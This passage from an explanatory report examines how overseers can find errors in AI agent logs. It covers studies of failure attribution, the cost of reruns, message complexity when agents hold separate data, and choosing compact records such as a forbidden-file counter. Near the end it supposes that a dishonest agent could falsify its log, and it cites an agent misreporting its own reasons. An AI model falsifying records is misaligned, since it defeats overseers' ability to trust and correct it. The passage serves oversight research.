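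Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect human oversight to get worse because agents produce text faster than people can read it, and users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention. Mitchell and her co-authors also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs. The experiment does not directly support this last claim, since participants with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. With 36 participants, though, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, so skill clearly mattered.

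### Giving the log to another AI

An overseer who can't read a long log could ask a language model to read it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on logs from teams of language-model agents that had failed at a task, such as finding information on the web. The model had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one that would have turned the failure into a success if corrected.

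The test set, called Who&When, contains 184 logs from 127 teams. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guesses. It was best at naming the step when it judged one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. On the longest logs, which had around 100 steps or more, it almost never found the right step.

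Zhang and colleagues also had the model repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The same kind of search finds an altered block in a file with very little communication, because a fingerprint shows which half differs. No such test shows which half of a log contains a mistake, so the model had to guess at every stage, and it found the step with the mistake about 14% of the time.

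Part of the problem was that the logs left things out. They recorded what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and tested how much each part of the record helped:

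| What the attribution program could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| outputs, plus the task and the team's design | 56% | 19% |
| outputs, plus everything each agent read | 57% | 23% |
| the complete record | 66% | 30% |
| the complete record, and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

In these tests the program also knew the correct answer to the task. Without it, the best scores fell to 61% and 28%.

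Even with a complete record and reruns, the program therefore picked the wrong step two times out of three. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about which step is right. The experts who labelled the runs often disagreed at first, and the answer can depend on the definition used. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting its step would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the second, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the error.

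A newer test set, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts' judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The error's position is therefore known, but planted errors may not resemble those agents make on their own. Attribution methods from October 2026, such as *DeFA* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026), use this set. *BLADE* first removes leftover data that would reveal where the error is.

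### When each agent holds part of the data

A complete log brings together what all the agents knew. If each agent keeps its own part, the agents have to send each other messages to answer questions about the whole. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) worked out how many messages three kinds of question need. They also counted the steps in the longest chain that must happen in sequence, which roughly determines how long the team takes. The agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and each gets an equal share of an input with N entries.

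| Question for a team of w agents | Messages | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value stored under this name? | a constant number | a constant number |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | order w | at most order N/w + log w |
| Where does this chain of k facts lead? | order k | order k |

In the two-party model, the odd-or-even question takes only two bits, because each party can report whether its own count is odd. That model doesn't measure the work of counting. The number of steps a transformer needs is proportional to the length of its share, so splitting the count among more agents saves time but requires more messages. With 1,024 entries and 32 agents, the formula gives about 37 sequential steps instead of 1,024, ignoring constant factors.

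Adding agents doesn't speed up the third kind of question, such as "Who is the boss of George's friend?" If one agent knows who George's friend is and another knows that person's boss, the second can't answer until it hears from the first. Tracing a failure back through a team can take the same form, although this is an interpretation and not part of the paper. Suppose one agent deleted a file because a second had reported it unused, and the second had relied on a search by a third. If each agent keeps its own log, the overseer has to question them in turn. A merged log removes the need for messages, but the overseer still has to follow the links one by one.

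Using Llama models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared their protocols with a majority vote among agents that each read the whole input. The protocols did better on long odd-or-even questions and long chains of facts. On the shortest chains, with four links, the vote sometimes did better, probably because each extra round of messages gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

### Four separate costs

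The resources an overseer uses may include the bits a person reads, computation, and reruns of events to test a baseline, as well as the bits exchanged.

Rerunning the agent is separate work from reading the log, because the log records what happened, while the decisive step depends on what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that some attribution methods define the cause by such a correction but estimate its effect from the log without carrying it out. They also describe an experiment that did run its comparison, to test how summarizing an agent's memory affects its later work. The experimenters continued runs from 590 points, three to five times each with and without the latest summary, for a total of 3,540 to 5,900 continuations.

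When chance affects the outcome, a single rerun is weak evidence of what an action caused. If an action doubles the risk of failure from 10% to 20%, an overseer needs about 200 runs with the action and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Restoring an old state can also change the outcome by itself. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a method, ReplayRCA, that accounts for this by comparing each changed action with a replay of the original one.

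The studies ran into different limits:

| Study | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | reading by a person | participants had all the code but found revealing evidence in only 35 of 71 cases |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | reading by a person | developers relied on plans, tests and skimming |
| Zhang and colleagues | computation, and gaps in the logs | the model barely beat random guesses at naming the step |
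| Chen and colleagues | computation, once the record was complete | fuller records added 13 percentage points for the step, and reruns added 3 |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp | rerunning | restored runs often differed from the original until the researchers also restored the position in the stream of random numbers |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | computation for odd-or-even questions, messages for chains of facts | proofs, and tests on Llama models |

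"Reading" here includes knowing what to look for. The programs in the first study were short enough to read in full, so the number of bits wasn't the obstacle. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, experts decided which answers were right, so a rerun that proved an expert wrong would have counted as a mistake. The small gain from reruns in that experiment therefore doesn't show that reruns are unimportant.

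Only the last study measures communication between parties with separate data, and communication is the main limit for just one of its three kinds of question. The other two kinds would be just as hard for an overseer who already had all the data.

### Choosing what to record

The theory takes each party's data as given, but an overseer who sets up a system can decide what it records, who keeps the record, and what form the record takes. Chen and colleagues found that recording what the agents read, along with the task and the team's design, nearly doubled the share of steps the program got right. Who keeps the record matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent was confidently mistaken about its reasons 10% of the time, and a dishonest agent could falsify a log before committing to it. The right form can let the overseer avoid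 reading or exchanging most of the record.

Suppose a file server holds eight files, and files 3, 5 and 8 are forbidden. The agent has to ask the server for each file it opens, so the server learns the file's number without any extra communication. If the server has the forbidden list, it can keep a running count of the different forbidden files the agent has opened:

| File the agent opens | Forbidden? | Count |
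|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 1 |
| 7 | no | 1 |
| 8 | yes | 2 |

When the day ends, the server sends the overseer the number 2. The overseer learns that there was a violation and that leaving out any single file would not have prevented it. With a million files, the count fits in a 20-bit message. Without the count, an overseer and an agent who each held one of the lists would need to exchange about a million bits to answer either question with certainty.

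To choose this summary, the overseer has to know the question and the forbidden list before the agent opens its first file. Suppose the overseer decides the next day that file 8 should have been allowed. The overseer can still tell from the count that there was a violation, but can no longer tell whether skipping a single file would have prevented it. The count would be 2 whether the agent had opened files 5 and 8, of which only file 5 is still forbidden, or files 3 and 5, which both are.

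A summary that worked for every possible list of forbidden files would have to be as long as the full log. Any two different logs differ in at least one file, and if that file were the only forbidden one, the correct answers for the two logs would differ. Each of the 2^n possible logs therefore needs its own summary, which takes n bits. This is a short derivation, not a published theorem. If the overseer can narrow the possibilities to 1,000 lists, the summary needs only 1,000 bits, each recording whether the agent opened anything on one of the lists.

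Automatic tests for code have the same limitation. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the faulty bills in a single failed check, but only if somebody had thought of refunds when writing the tests. The overseer should therefore also keep the full log, for questions nobody thought of in advance. Storing it costs little money, although answering a new question from it may again take hours of reading.
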